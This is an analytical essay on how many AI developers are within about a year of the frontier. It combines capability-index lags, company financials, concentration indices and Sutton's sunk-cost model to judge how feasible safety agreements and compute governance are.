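# How many near-frontier AI developers will exist, and why the number matters for coordination

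## What is being counted, and why the number matters

Only a few organisations can build artificial intelligence (AI) models close in ability to the world's best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders, and a group of mostly Chinese companies follows some months behind. How many there will be in the coming years is partly a question for industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies why some markets support hundreds of firms and others three or four. The number matters for safety because an agreement to test AI models, or to limit or slow their development, can only work if it covers the organisations able to build them.

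### What a frontier model costs

This section counts developers of general-purpose models, each of which can write prose and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build these models in stages. They first gather and clean a very large body of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes this data while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. People rate its answers, or software checks its mathematics and code, and further training rewards the better answers. The report estimates that the resources needed to develop a leading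 system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

That figure understates the full cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute (processing power) for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs for the models OpenAI released. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data and other research. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in January 2026, and their final runs took about 23% and 12% of research compute spending respectively. Final runs took less than half of the research compute at all three companies, though the sample is small and the estimates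 have wide error bars.

OpenAI's accounts give the proportions for a whole company. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the audited figures and published them in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The 2025 split below comes from ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026).

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
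| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cost of revenue (the direct cost of serving customers) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |

TechSpot pointed out that research alone cost more than the company's entire revenue in both years. Research spending does not depend on the number of customers, and once the model exists, answering one more question (inference) costs little. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) bases its analysis of the industry on this combination of a high fixed cost and a low cost per answer. The combination creates large economies of scale, meaning that the average cost of an answer falls as a developer sells more of them. As an illustration, using arithmetic that is not from a published source, a developer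 that spends $19 billion a year on research and serves a billion people, about the monthly audience that Fortune (2026) reported for ChatGPT in June, spends $19 on research per user. A rival with the same research spending and 50 million users spends $380 per user.

Each answer costs little, but the total is high. OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57% of its revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company split its compute that year about evenly between research and serving users. Newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute per question than earlier models did. Selling AI is therefore much less like selling copies of finished software than the phrase "high fixed cost, low marginal cost" suggests. The advantage of size comes from spreading the cost of research over more users, and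 it is smaller than it would be if answers cost nothing to produce.

Developers must also raise and spend the money before they know what the model will be worth commercially, which *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) counts among the forces favouring concentration. Outside investors have carried much of the risk. OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Anthropic is in a better position. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against $5.6 billion in compute costs, though the company had also raised $65 billion from investors in late May. Google and Meta can draw on the profits of their older businesses. A newcomer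 without a wealthy parent company has to persuade investors to put up billions for a product that does not exist yet.

### Who counts as near the frontier

The frontier is the capability of the best AI models at a given date. A near-frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at most about twelve months behind it. This cut-off is a choice, and it affects the count. Three months would exclude most of the companies that imitate the leaders, while two years would include organisations whose models are not close to the best. One reason to choose a year is that Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If an agreement covered only organisations within three months of the frontier, outsiders would soon offer the capabilities its members had agreed to withhold.

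Within this group, the leading developers are the few that compete to have the best model. Fast followers reach the same capabilities months later, at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Followers partly make up for this gap by learning from published research and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation depends on a stronger model, it can bring a company near the frontier but cannot by itself advance it.

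Whatever cut-off is used, counts based on public releases will tend to make the field look closer together than it is. Developers use some models internally that they have not released, and outsiders cannot test these. If a leading developer keeps its best model to itself for six months, a follower that seems to be eight months behind is further back than that.

### Sunk costs

How many developers can survive near the frontier depends on their sunk costs, meaning the up-front spending they cannot recover if they leave the market. Much AI spending is sunk, though less than the headline sums suggest. A failed experiment has no resale value, but a data centre has some. SpaceX built large data centres for its own AI work and now rents out part of the capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Long contracts fall somewhere in between. Tully reports that Anthropic's prospectus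 lists $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, of which 70% by value is non-cancellable. Anthropic owes that $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, and could recover some of it only by finding another user, if the contracts allow that.

Economists distinguish two kinds of sunk cost, and the forecast depends on which kind AI developers face. An exogenous sunk cost is an entry cost that is set by technology and does not vary with the size of the market. For example, a launderette's drains, wiring and fittings cost about as much in a town of ten thousand people as in a city of a million, and an owner who spent ten times the usual sum on them would attract few extra customers. As the population grows, more launderettes can cover their costs, so more open.

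An endogenous sunk cost is up-front spending on quality that firms choose, and raise as the market grows. Daily newspapers are an example. Readers prefer the paper with better reporting, and an investigation costs the same whether ten thousand people read it or a million. A small town can support only a modest newsroom. In a large city, a publisher who hires more reporters can win enough readers to cover their wages, and rival papers must match the hiring or lose readers. A new paper therefore needs a larger newsroom to compete in a larger city. A city ten times as large may end up with about the same number of serious newspapers, each far more expensive to run. Economists call a market a natural oligopoly when it supports only a few high-quality firms however large it becomes.

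AI looks more like the newspaper than the launderette, because developers choose how much to spend rather than paying a standard entry fee. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai $216 million, against OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, and all three had models to sell. The bigger spenders are trying to build better models, and their spending keeps rising. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Epoch AI suggests one reason is that leads at the frontier are short, so a company that stopped improving its models would find it hard to keep its advantage. Rising spending alone doesn't show that AI is like the newspaper, since spending would also rise if the technology had simply become more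 expensive for everyone. For the comparison to hold, customers must reward quality enough to make the extra spending worthwhile, and developers must be spending more because the market is larger.

### Counting firms and measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms dominate a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust agencies use when they judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

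A hypothetical market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared shares) of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the four firms had equal shares, the index would be 2,500. If one held 85% and the others 5% each, it would be 7,300. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Although all three markets have four firms, that number is about 3.3 in the first, 4 in the second and 1.4 in the third.

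The index is usually more informative than the count for studying prices, because a firm with 5% of sales does little to restrain one with 85%. But it can mislead when applied to a safety agreement. If a fifth firm enters the first market and takes two percentage points from the largest, the index falls from 3,000 to 2,848, a small change by antitrust standards. Yet if the newcomer's model is as capable as the others, the agreement has to include a fifth party, and that firm's small sales offer no protection if it refuses to join. The main measure for safety agreements therefore has to be the number of organisations able to build near-frontier models, with the index as a supplement to show how unequal they are.

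Counting developers also assumes they are independent of one another, which is only partly true in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, some of which build competing models. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* argues for this reason that competition policy must consider the entire supply chain, not only the number of visible model providers.

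### Why the number might matter

The simplest reason to care about the number is that fewer developers means fewer parties to persuade. If each has to be satisfied with the conduct of every other, four developers make six pairs and twenty make 190. Each additional developer may also matter more when there are only a few. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models AI profits by assuming that market power is inversely proportional to the number of firms, so most of the decline comes between a monopoly and a small oligopoly, and little between ten firms and twenty-five. That result is about profits and follows from the assumption. Cooperation on safety may not decline in the same way, but if it does, the difference between three developers and six deserves more attention than the difference between fifteen and thirty.

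Fewer developers would also be easier to monitor, because an inspector would have to learn the inner workings of each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those used only internally.

The number of developers also matters for compute governance, which uses control over chips and data centres to see or limit what developers do. This relies on large training runs needing so many chips that the sites are hard to hide. OpenAI's compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. With fewer developers, the chips suited to frontier training might be concentrated in fewer places. But the number of developers only partly determines where the chips are, since much of the world's AI compute is not in the hands of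 the top developers, as Epoch AI has pointed out. A regulator who knew every near-frontier developer would still have to find out who was using the rest.

The worry about having few developers, however, is that it concentrates power. Vipra and Korinek list higher prices, greater inequality, companies that capture their regulators, and an economy exposed to the faults of one or two models that everybody uses. They also grant that concentration might help safety, because competitive pressure can push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. A smaller field could therefore make coordination easier while still causing these other harms.

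Any forecast of the number has to start with a count of the developers near the frontier today. Applying a model of how rising sunk costs limit the number of firms to figures from the AI industry then gives an estimate. This estimate needs correcting because imitation is cheap and because a lead in AI may help a developer extend its lead. The corrected number, or more likely range, can then be used to judge what safety agreements, monitoring and chip controls could achieve.

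## Counting the developers near the frontier today

On 1 September 2026, ten organisations had a model within twelve months of the world's best, judging by test scores. Only two were within three months. Published counts of developers in the industry range from about three to 47, mostly because they measure different things.

### Measuring the distance in months

No single benchmark, or standardised test for AI models, can rank every developer over several years, because old benchmarks become too easy and older models were never tested on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several of them, and gives more weight to results on harder ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only the differences between scores are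 meaningful.

There are two reasonable ways to turn a gap in points into months. A lag "by date" is the time since the world's best model first passed the follower's best score. On 1 September, the Chinese start-up Moonshot's best score was 157.3, which OpenAI had passed with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, so Moonshot was 5.9 months behind. A lag "by pace" divides the gap in points by the usual rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Moonshot was 5.2 points behind the leader, which gives a lag of 4.4 months (5.2 ÷ 14 × 12).

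The scores below are Epoch AI's as of 1 September 2026. The months are illustrative figures calculated from those scores, not taken from a published source. The last column lists newer models that appear in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a later test of AI agents on tax work.

| Developer | Best model on 1 September 2026 | ECI | Months behind, by date | Months behind, by pace | Newer model by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
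| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.9 | 4.4 | – |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.9 | 4.6 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.9 | 5.2 | – |
| SpaceX, formerly xAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Grok 4.7 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
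| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 | Muse Wonder 1.0 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.4 | 9.0 | GLM-5.3 |
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.8 | 10.6 | – |
| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 12.8 | 12.6 | – |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 17.0 | 16.6 | – |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.5 | 17.1 | Mistral Large 4 |

With a three-month cut-off, only Anthropic and OpenAI count as near the frontier. With a six-month cut-off, the count is five by date and six by pace, which adds SpaceX. With a twelve-month cut-off, it is ten by either measure.

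A six-month cut-off gives an unreliable count because the six developers from Moonshot down to Meta score within 2.2 points of one another. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3 alone is wider than that, running from 154.7 to 159.7. The six could easily rank in a different order, and a slightly different cut-off would move the count anywhere between two and eight. Fewer developers are near the twelve-month cut-off, but that count is also uncertain. Thinking Machines is just inside, and its lag by date would have been almost thirteen months if it had scored a fifth of a point lower. MiniMax is just outside. The twelve-month count is therefore better stated as nine to eleven than as ten.

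The list also has gaps. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, and neither ByteDance nor Tencent has a score here, though both build large models of their own. Tencent's Hy4 Preview did better than any other Chinese model on Surge AI's tax test. Either company might belong in the count.

Most of these developers have released newer models since September. Google's position probably understates its strength, since the scored model comes from its lighter Flash line and Gemini 4 Argon came out later. Even if no developer had improved, eight of the ten would still be within twelve months by date in early December 2026. Z.ai, which has since released GLM-5.3, and Thinking Machines would have dropped out. Lags by pace are less stable, because a large improvement by one leading developer immediately widens everyone else's gap in points.

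### What other counts measure

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight over three years, with data running to April 2026. A model is on this frontier if no other model offers higher quality at its price. Eight is close to ten, but partly by coincidence. A cheap model of middling ability can be on the economic frontier, and a very capable one can miss it because a rival sells the same quality for less. The measure therefore suits questions about customers' choices better than questions about a safety agreement, which has to cover dangerous capabilities at any price.

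The count of developers is much larger without a minimum standard for model quality. The OECD found 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

Another way to count is to include every developer that has surpassed a fixed older model. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 developers whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024 on the LMSYS leaderboard (now LM Arena), where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The first draft of the paper, fourteen months earlier, had described a market in which OpenAI alone had a significant lead. By November 2024, the original GPT-4 was twenty months old and 154 points behind the leading model, which by the leaderboard's formula would have beaten it in about 71% of votes. Because this method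 compares developers with a fixed model, the count cannot fall even if the leaders pull far ahead of the rest.

The count depended as much on the choice of test as on the choice of bar. On Epoch AI's scores, only six developers had passed the original GPT-4 by the same month: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI scores fewer developers. It had not yet scored xAI, for example, which was third on the voters' leaderboard. Models also win votes by giving answers that people like, while most benchmarks measure whether an answer is right.

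Comparing developers with the current leader avoids relying on a fixed threshold that becomes outdated. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that the number of developers within 100 Arena points of the leader grew 2.4-fold between July 2024 and September 2026. The number within 200 points grew only 1.4-fold, so growth was fastest near the top. A model 100 points behind the leader wins about 36% of votes against it. Many users would hardly notice that gap, which makes this a generous definition of being close.

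Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer knows how much it has used before anyone tests the model. *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was also based on training compute. Forecasters estimated 5.6 labs in September 2025 and six that November, shortly before the closing date. Manifold, another forecasting site, reproduced the list of companies that qualified in April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

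Counting developers by compute can include some that are nowhere near the frontier. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023), a related question, resolved "yes" on 6 September 2023, probably because the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B that day. The model was very large, but its ECI score of 111.7 was slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo's and more than 14 points below GPT-4's. The best models of that period were improving by six points a year, so the gap with GPT-4 was equivalent to more than two years of progress.

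A count based on training compute can also leave out developers that belong in it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro in April 2026 with 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than half of what OpenAI used for the original GPT-4, yet V4 Pro scores 23 points higher. Grok 4 took roughly seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored three points lower, though both compute estimates are speculative. Counts of models above a legal compute threshold, such as the forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, have the same weakness.

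The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib put the number of developers at three to three and a half. In September 2026, that would have been much closer to the number competing for first place than to the number within a year of the lead.

### Three concentration indices for one industry

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index varies just as much. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports it on three bases. The last column below gives the equivalent number of equal-sized participants.

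| Basis | Date | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, by provider | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Frontier models released, by country | January to July 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 |

American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. By that standard AI looks fragmented among firms and highly concentrated among countries.

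None of the three is a good substitute for a count of near-frontier developers. The release index counts a minor model the same as a flagship, and its sample of 164 "frontier" models in 2025 is far too broad for a twelve-month cut-off. The usage index comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes software developers' requests to many companies' models. It misses everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so it probably makes the market look less concentrated than it is. Akimitsu cautions that the usage index is a snapshot of one platform, and that the 2026 country figure is based on only 23 models.

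The trend in usage may be more reliable than the level. Raman and colleagues found that the effective number of developers on OpenRouter, calculated as in the last column above, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Among the models they could match to Arena scores, those within 150 points of the leader received 70% of the traffic. Users spread their requests over more companies while staying fairly close to the frontier.

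### When scores flatter a follower

Whether Moonshot counts as a leading developer depends on the measure. When it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Those results support including Moonshot. The case is less clear on the ECI, where Kimi K3 is 0.4 points behind Opus 4.8 and 3.7 behind Sol. Surge AI's tax test supports excluding Moonshot, since none of Kimi K3's attempts reached the 95% on the marking scheme needed to pass.

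The tax test deserves limited weight because it covers one profession and even the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8% of attempts. Meta's Muse Wonder beat GPT-6 Astra by 6% to 4.8%, which few people would take as a general ranking of the two. Still, no Chinese model scored above 1.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 all scored zero. This fits Epoch AI's warning that some evidence suggests open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate how far behind they are.

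If the scores make all the Chinese developers look three months closer to the frontier than they are, the six-month count by date would fall from five to three, because Moonshot and Alibaba would drop out. The twelve-month count would fall from ten to nine, losing only Z.ai. This is a practical argument for the wider cut-off, since its count changes little even with a fair amount of error in the scores.

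Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones suffer from similar problems. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models followed an average of seven months later, with a range of four to fourteen months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at only 2.7%. The two findings are compatible because percentage differences on an arbitrary scale are a poor guide to how many months separate two models. In September, Kimi K3's ECI score was only 3% below Claude Fable 5's, but it was almost six months behind by date.

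The measured lag is shorter for open-weight models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an analysis the previous October. They also found an average gap of eight points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months. Some of the discrepancy may come from when the lag is measured, since a follower's lag is smallest on release day. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind by date when it came out and 5.9 months behind six weeks later, though the model had not changed.

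Distillation raises a different problem, because a model's score may be accurate but misleading about whether its developer can keep up on its own. A company that relies on distillation still belongs in the near-frontier count, but it might not stay there if the leading developers stopped releasing models or found a way to block the copying. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation, so excluding these companies would involve a lot of guesswork.

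Counting only public models can understate how far the followers lag. If Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model in private use three months ahead of their public best, and nobody else did, every follower's lag would grow by three months. The number of developers within twelve months of the frontier, counted by date, would drop from ten to eight, or to five if the private lead were six months. If the followers also hold back models, the correction is smaller and may be zero.

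### Companies, owners and countries

The table counts companies that decide for themselves what to train. Counting owners instead would matter if one company controlled two developers, but none of the ten controls another. Investment can still make it unclear whether to count two developers separately. For example, the April 2023 list behind the Metaculus question treated Microsoft and OpenAI as separate frontier labs, although Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and, as Korinek and Vipra note, had given it close to $14 billion by late 2024.

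Counting by country gives the smallest and probably the most stable number. Of the ten developers in the twelve-month group, six are American and four are Chinese. Europe's best-placed developer, Mistral, was 17 to 20 months behind, so even an eighteen-month cut-off would include it by only one of the two methods. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments might therefore cover all ten developers, provided that each government could hold its own companies to it.

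It is less clear which of the two countries produces more models. Stanford's index counted 50 models from American organisations and 30 from Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global. Akimitsu, using Epoch AI's data for 2025, found 79 Chinese frontier models and 68 American ones. The order may reverse because a wider sample includes many more mid-sized releases. The number of models a country produces is a poor guide to how many of its companies are near the frontier.

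### Who has joined and who has left

The number of developers near the frontier was hardly an issue in 2023. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release that March. Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months.

The table's method also shows how the twelve-month group has grown. The calculation for 2024 uses a pace of six points a year, the rate before "reasoning" models arrived.

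| 1 September | Within twelve months, by date | Within twelve months, by pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 7 |
| 2025 | 10 | 7 |
| 2026 | 10 | 10 |

Both methods show growth since 2024, but at different times. OpenAI's first reasoning models raised the frontier sharply in September 2024. A year later, Meta, Mistral and Microsoft were already far behind in points, but they were still less than twelve months behind by date because their scores were above the frontier that existed before those models.

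The total can stay the same while the companies in it change. In the count by date, Microsoft and Mistral left the group between September 2025 and September 2026, while Z.ai and Thinking Machines joined. Mistral was 2.5 points from the top in the summer of 2024 and has kept improving since, but more slowly than the leaders. Stability AI, Databricks, Salesforce and the Chinese start-up Baichuan all have models from 2023 on Epoch AI's list, but none from 2025 or 2026. Mergers have removed few developers. Google combined its Brain and DeepMind laboratories in 2023, and xAI still builds its own models after becoming part of SpaceX.

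Meta shows how quickly a developer can catch up after falling behind. At the start of April 2026, its best score still came from Llama 4 Maverick, and leading models had passed that score almost nineteen months earlier. Meta then released Muse Spark, which put it less than five months behind. A count taken that March would have left Meta out, even though it had the money, chips and staff to return within weeks. Anyone drafting a safety agreement would also want a list of organisations that could return to near the frontier.

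Such lists are hard to get right. The April 2023 list named Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as the companies that would qualify with about ten times more training compute. Of these four, only Meta is in the twelve-month group today. The forecasters did better on geography, giving an 83% chance of "yes" on dschwarz and will_aldred's (2023) *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, which resolved "yes" in May 2024.

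Four of the ten current members were founded in 2023 or later: xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines. xAI took 17 months to reach third place on the LMSYS leaderboard, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that the field was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Metaculus forecasters are less sure that it will stay so open. They gave a 45% chance that, before 2030, two or three new labs will become leading ones within two years of their founding, and a 41% chance that one or none will.

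## How rising sunk costs limit the number of firms

The number of near-frontier developers has grown since 2024, but much more slowly than the market. It should keep rising with the market if AI is like the launderette business, where the cost of entry stays roughly fixed. If AI is more like newspapers, where rivals spend more on quality as the market grows, further growth will mostly produce bigger research budgets. The economist John Sutton worked out the conditions for each outcome in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), and his model gives a formula for the number of firms.

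The model has three stages. Firms first decide whether to enter, and each entrant pays a set-up cost, σ. Each entrant then chooses its product's quality, u, and pays for it up front. Finally, the entrants compete for customers. Economists solve the stages in reverse order because a firm's decision to enter depends on what it would earn afterwards.

### When every firm sells the same quality

Suppose customers spend a total of S on the product whatever its price, and each unit costs c to produce. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given. Economists call this Cournot competition, and it suits industries where firms must build capacity before they set prices. *Changing Industry Structure* (Duvall and Ford, 2001) cites a result by Kreps and Scheinkman that such firms reach the Cournot outcome even if they then compete on price. The result fails when firms have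 a lot of idle capacity.

If the firms sell Q units in total, the price is S/Q. Selling one more unit brings a firm the price p, but it also pushes the price down slightly on every unit the firm already sells. For a firm with market share s, that loss is a fraction s of the price, so the extra unit adds p(1 − s) to its revenue. The firm expands until this equals the unit cost, c. With N equal firms, s is 1/N, and the price is

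p = cN/(N − 1).

If a unit costs $1 to produce, the price is $2 with two firms, $1.50 with three and $1.10 with eleven. With N firms, the gross margin, meaning the fraction of the price left after unit costs, is 1/N. Each firm's revenue is S/N, where S is total market revenue, so its gross profit is S/N².

Firms enter as long as gross profit covers the set-up cost. Entry stops when S/N² = σ, which gives

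N = √(S/σ).

A market worth 100 times the set-up cost supports ten firms, and one worth 400 times the set-up cost supports twenty. The number of firms grows without limit as the market grows, but more slowly than the market, because each entrant takes some of the customers and also lowers every firm's margin.

### When firms can pay for better quality

In the full model, a product of quality u has an up-front cost of

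F(u) = σ + (a/γ)(u^γ − 1).

A firm that offers only basic quality, u = 1, pays an up-front cost of σ. The constant a sets the cost of the first improvements, and the cost exponent γ sets how quickly further improvements become more expensive. Once spending on quality is much larger than σ, raising quality by 1% raises the up-front cost by about γ%. The unit cost is c at every level of quality.

Customers choose the product that offers the most quality per dollar, so a product that is 10% better can sell for 10% more. Because it costs no more to make, extra quality works exactly like a cost advantage, as Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, demonstrates. Suppose that N − 1 firms offer the same quality and one firm offers r times as much. The better firm's market share is then

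s = 1 − (N − 1)/(1 + (N − 1)r),

and its gross profit is s²S, since its margin still equals its share.

This expression shows why crowded markets are unstable. Suppose a firm with nine equal rivals improves its product by 10%. Its share rises from 10% to 17.4%, and its gross profit triples. With two rivals, the same improvement raises its share from 33.3% to 37.5% and its gross profit by only 27%. Profit grows more in the crowded market because the firm starts with a small share and has nine-tenths of the customers still to win. In general, for small improvements, raising quality by 1% raises gross profit by about 2(N − 1)²/N per cent.

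Two conditions now determine the number of firms. Each firm raises its quality until a further improvement would add as much to its up-front cost as to its gross profit. Firms also keep entering until gross profit only just covers the up-front cost. If the two sums are equal, and a further 1% of quality adds the same amount to each, then it must raise both by the same percentage. In a very large market, where set-up costs hardly matter, this means that 2(N − 1)²/N = γ, or

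(N − 1)²/N = γ/2.

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation, N² − (2 + γ/2)N + 1 = 0. Its smaller root is below one, and its larger root is the number of firms:

N = 1 + γ/4 + ¼√(γ² + 8γ).

The number of firms does not depend on the size of the market, S. A firm that outspends its rivals gains more in a larger market, so all firms spend more, and the extra spending uses up the profit that would otherwise attract new entrants.

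With a cost exponent of 5, for example, a market with sales of $10 billion has four firms, each of which sells $2.5 billion, earns a gross profit of $625 million and spends $563 million on quality. If sales grow to $100 billion, the market still has four firms, but each now spends $5.6 billion on quality. This tenfold increase makes the products only 58% better. Even so, no firm can avoid it, because a firm that kept its old budget while the other three raised theirs would lose all its customers.

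### From the formula to a number of firms

The cost exponent is therefore the main thing to know about a large market. The first two columns below follow from Sutton's formula, and the rest are illustrative calculations for a very large market with a whole number of equal firms.

| Cost exponent (γ) | N from the formula | Firms that can cover their costs | Up-front spending, % of sales | Profit after that spending, % of sales |
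|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 11 | 8 | 1 |

Sutton assumes that γ is above 1, so the first row is the limiting case. The number of firms rises with γ because a higher γ makes it more expensive to surpass rivals on quality. If 1% more quality costs 20% more, firms stop raising their spending early, and the market can support many firms with modest budgets.

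The number of firms a market can support is always rounded down to a whole number. With a cost exponent of 10, six firms make a small profit, but all seven would lose money if a seventh entered. Rounding down can also leave the existing firms with large profits. With an exponent of 2, the market has room for 2.6 firms, so two firms keep a quarter of their sales as profit, and these high profits don't mean more firms will enter, because a third would lose money.

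The formula also gives the smallest exponent at which a market can support a given number of equal firms, which is 16.2 for ten firms and 4.5 for four. If this model applies, ten leading developers can survive in a mature AI market only if a product that customers value 1% more costs at least 16% more to develop.

In smaller markets the set-up cost still matters, and the exact condition is

N = 2(N − 1)²/γ + (σ − a/γ)N³/S.

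The last term shrinks towards zero as S grows. If σ is larger than a/γ, the number of firms rises towards its limit. If σ is smaller, cheap entry first lets many firms in, and the number falls once the market is large enough for spending on quality to be profitable, as *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008) explains. The fall can begin early. In an example from *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011), with σ = 101, a = 300 and γ = 2, firms start to invest in quality when the market reaches a size of about 1,000. By the equation above, a third firm can cover its costs only while the market size is between about 910 and 1,320, and beyond that there is room for two firms.

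Customers may still gain from the change. Ford and Stern measure their benefit by quality per dollar, which keeps rising in the example after the number of firms starts to fall. If the market grows to 10,000 and N can be fractional, the price rises by about 10% while quality roughly triples.

### Why Sutton predicts a bound

The formula assumes equal firms, Cournot competition and a particular cost curve. These details are hard to observe, and other reasonable assumptions give different numbers. The number of firms also depends on history. In Ellickson's retailing example, the same costs can leave a town with one firm running several shops or several firms running one each. Sutton therefore looked for a result that holds across many models. He found a lower bound on concentration, meaning a limit on how far a market can fragment.

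His theorem, which Ellickson restates, needs only one assumption. Suppose a firm that spends K times as much as any rival is sure to earn a gross profit of at least a fraction δ of total market sales, S, however many rivals it has. Let F be the largest up-front budget among the existing firms. A newcomer could spend KF and earn at least δS. If no newcomer can profit by doing this, KF must be at least δS, so F is at least δS/K. The firm with that budget has to recover it from its own sales, so its share of the market must be at least δ/K. This minimum share does not depend on the size of the market.

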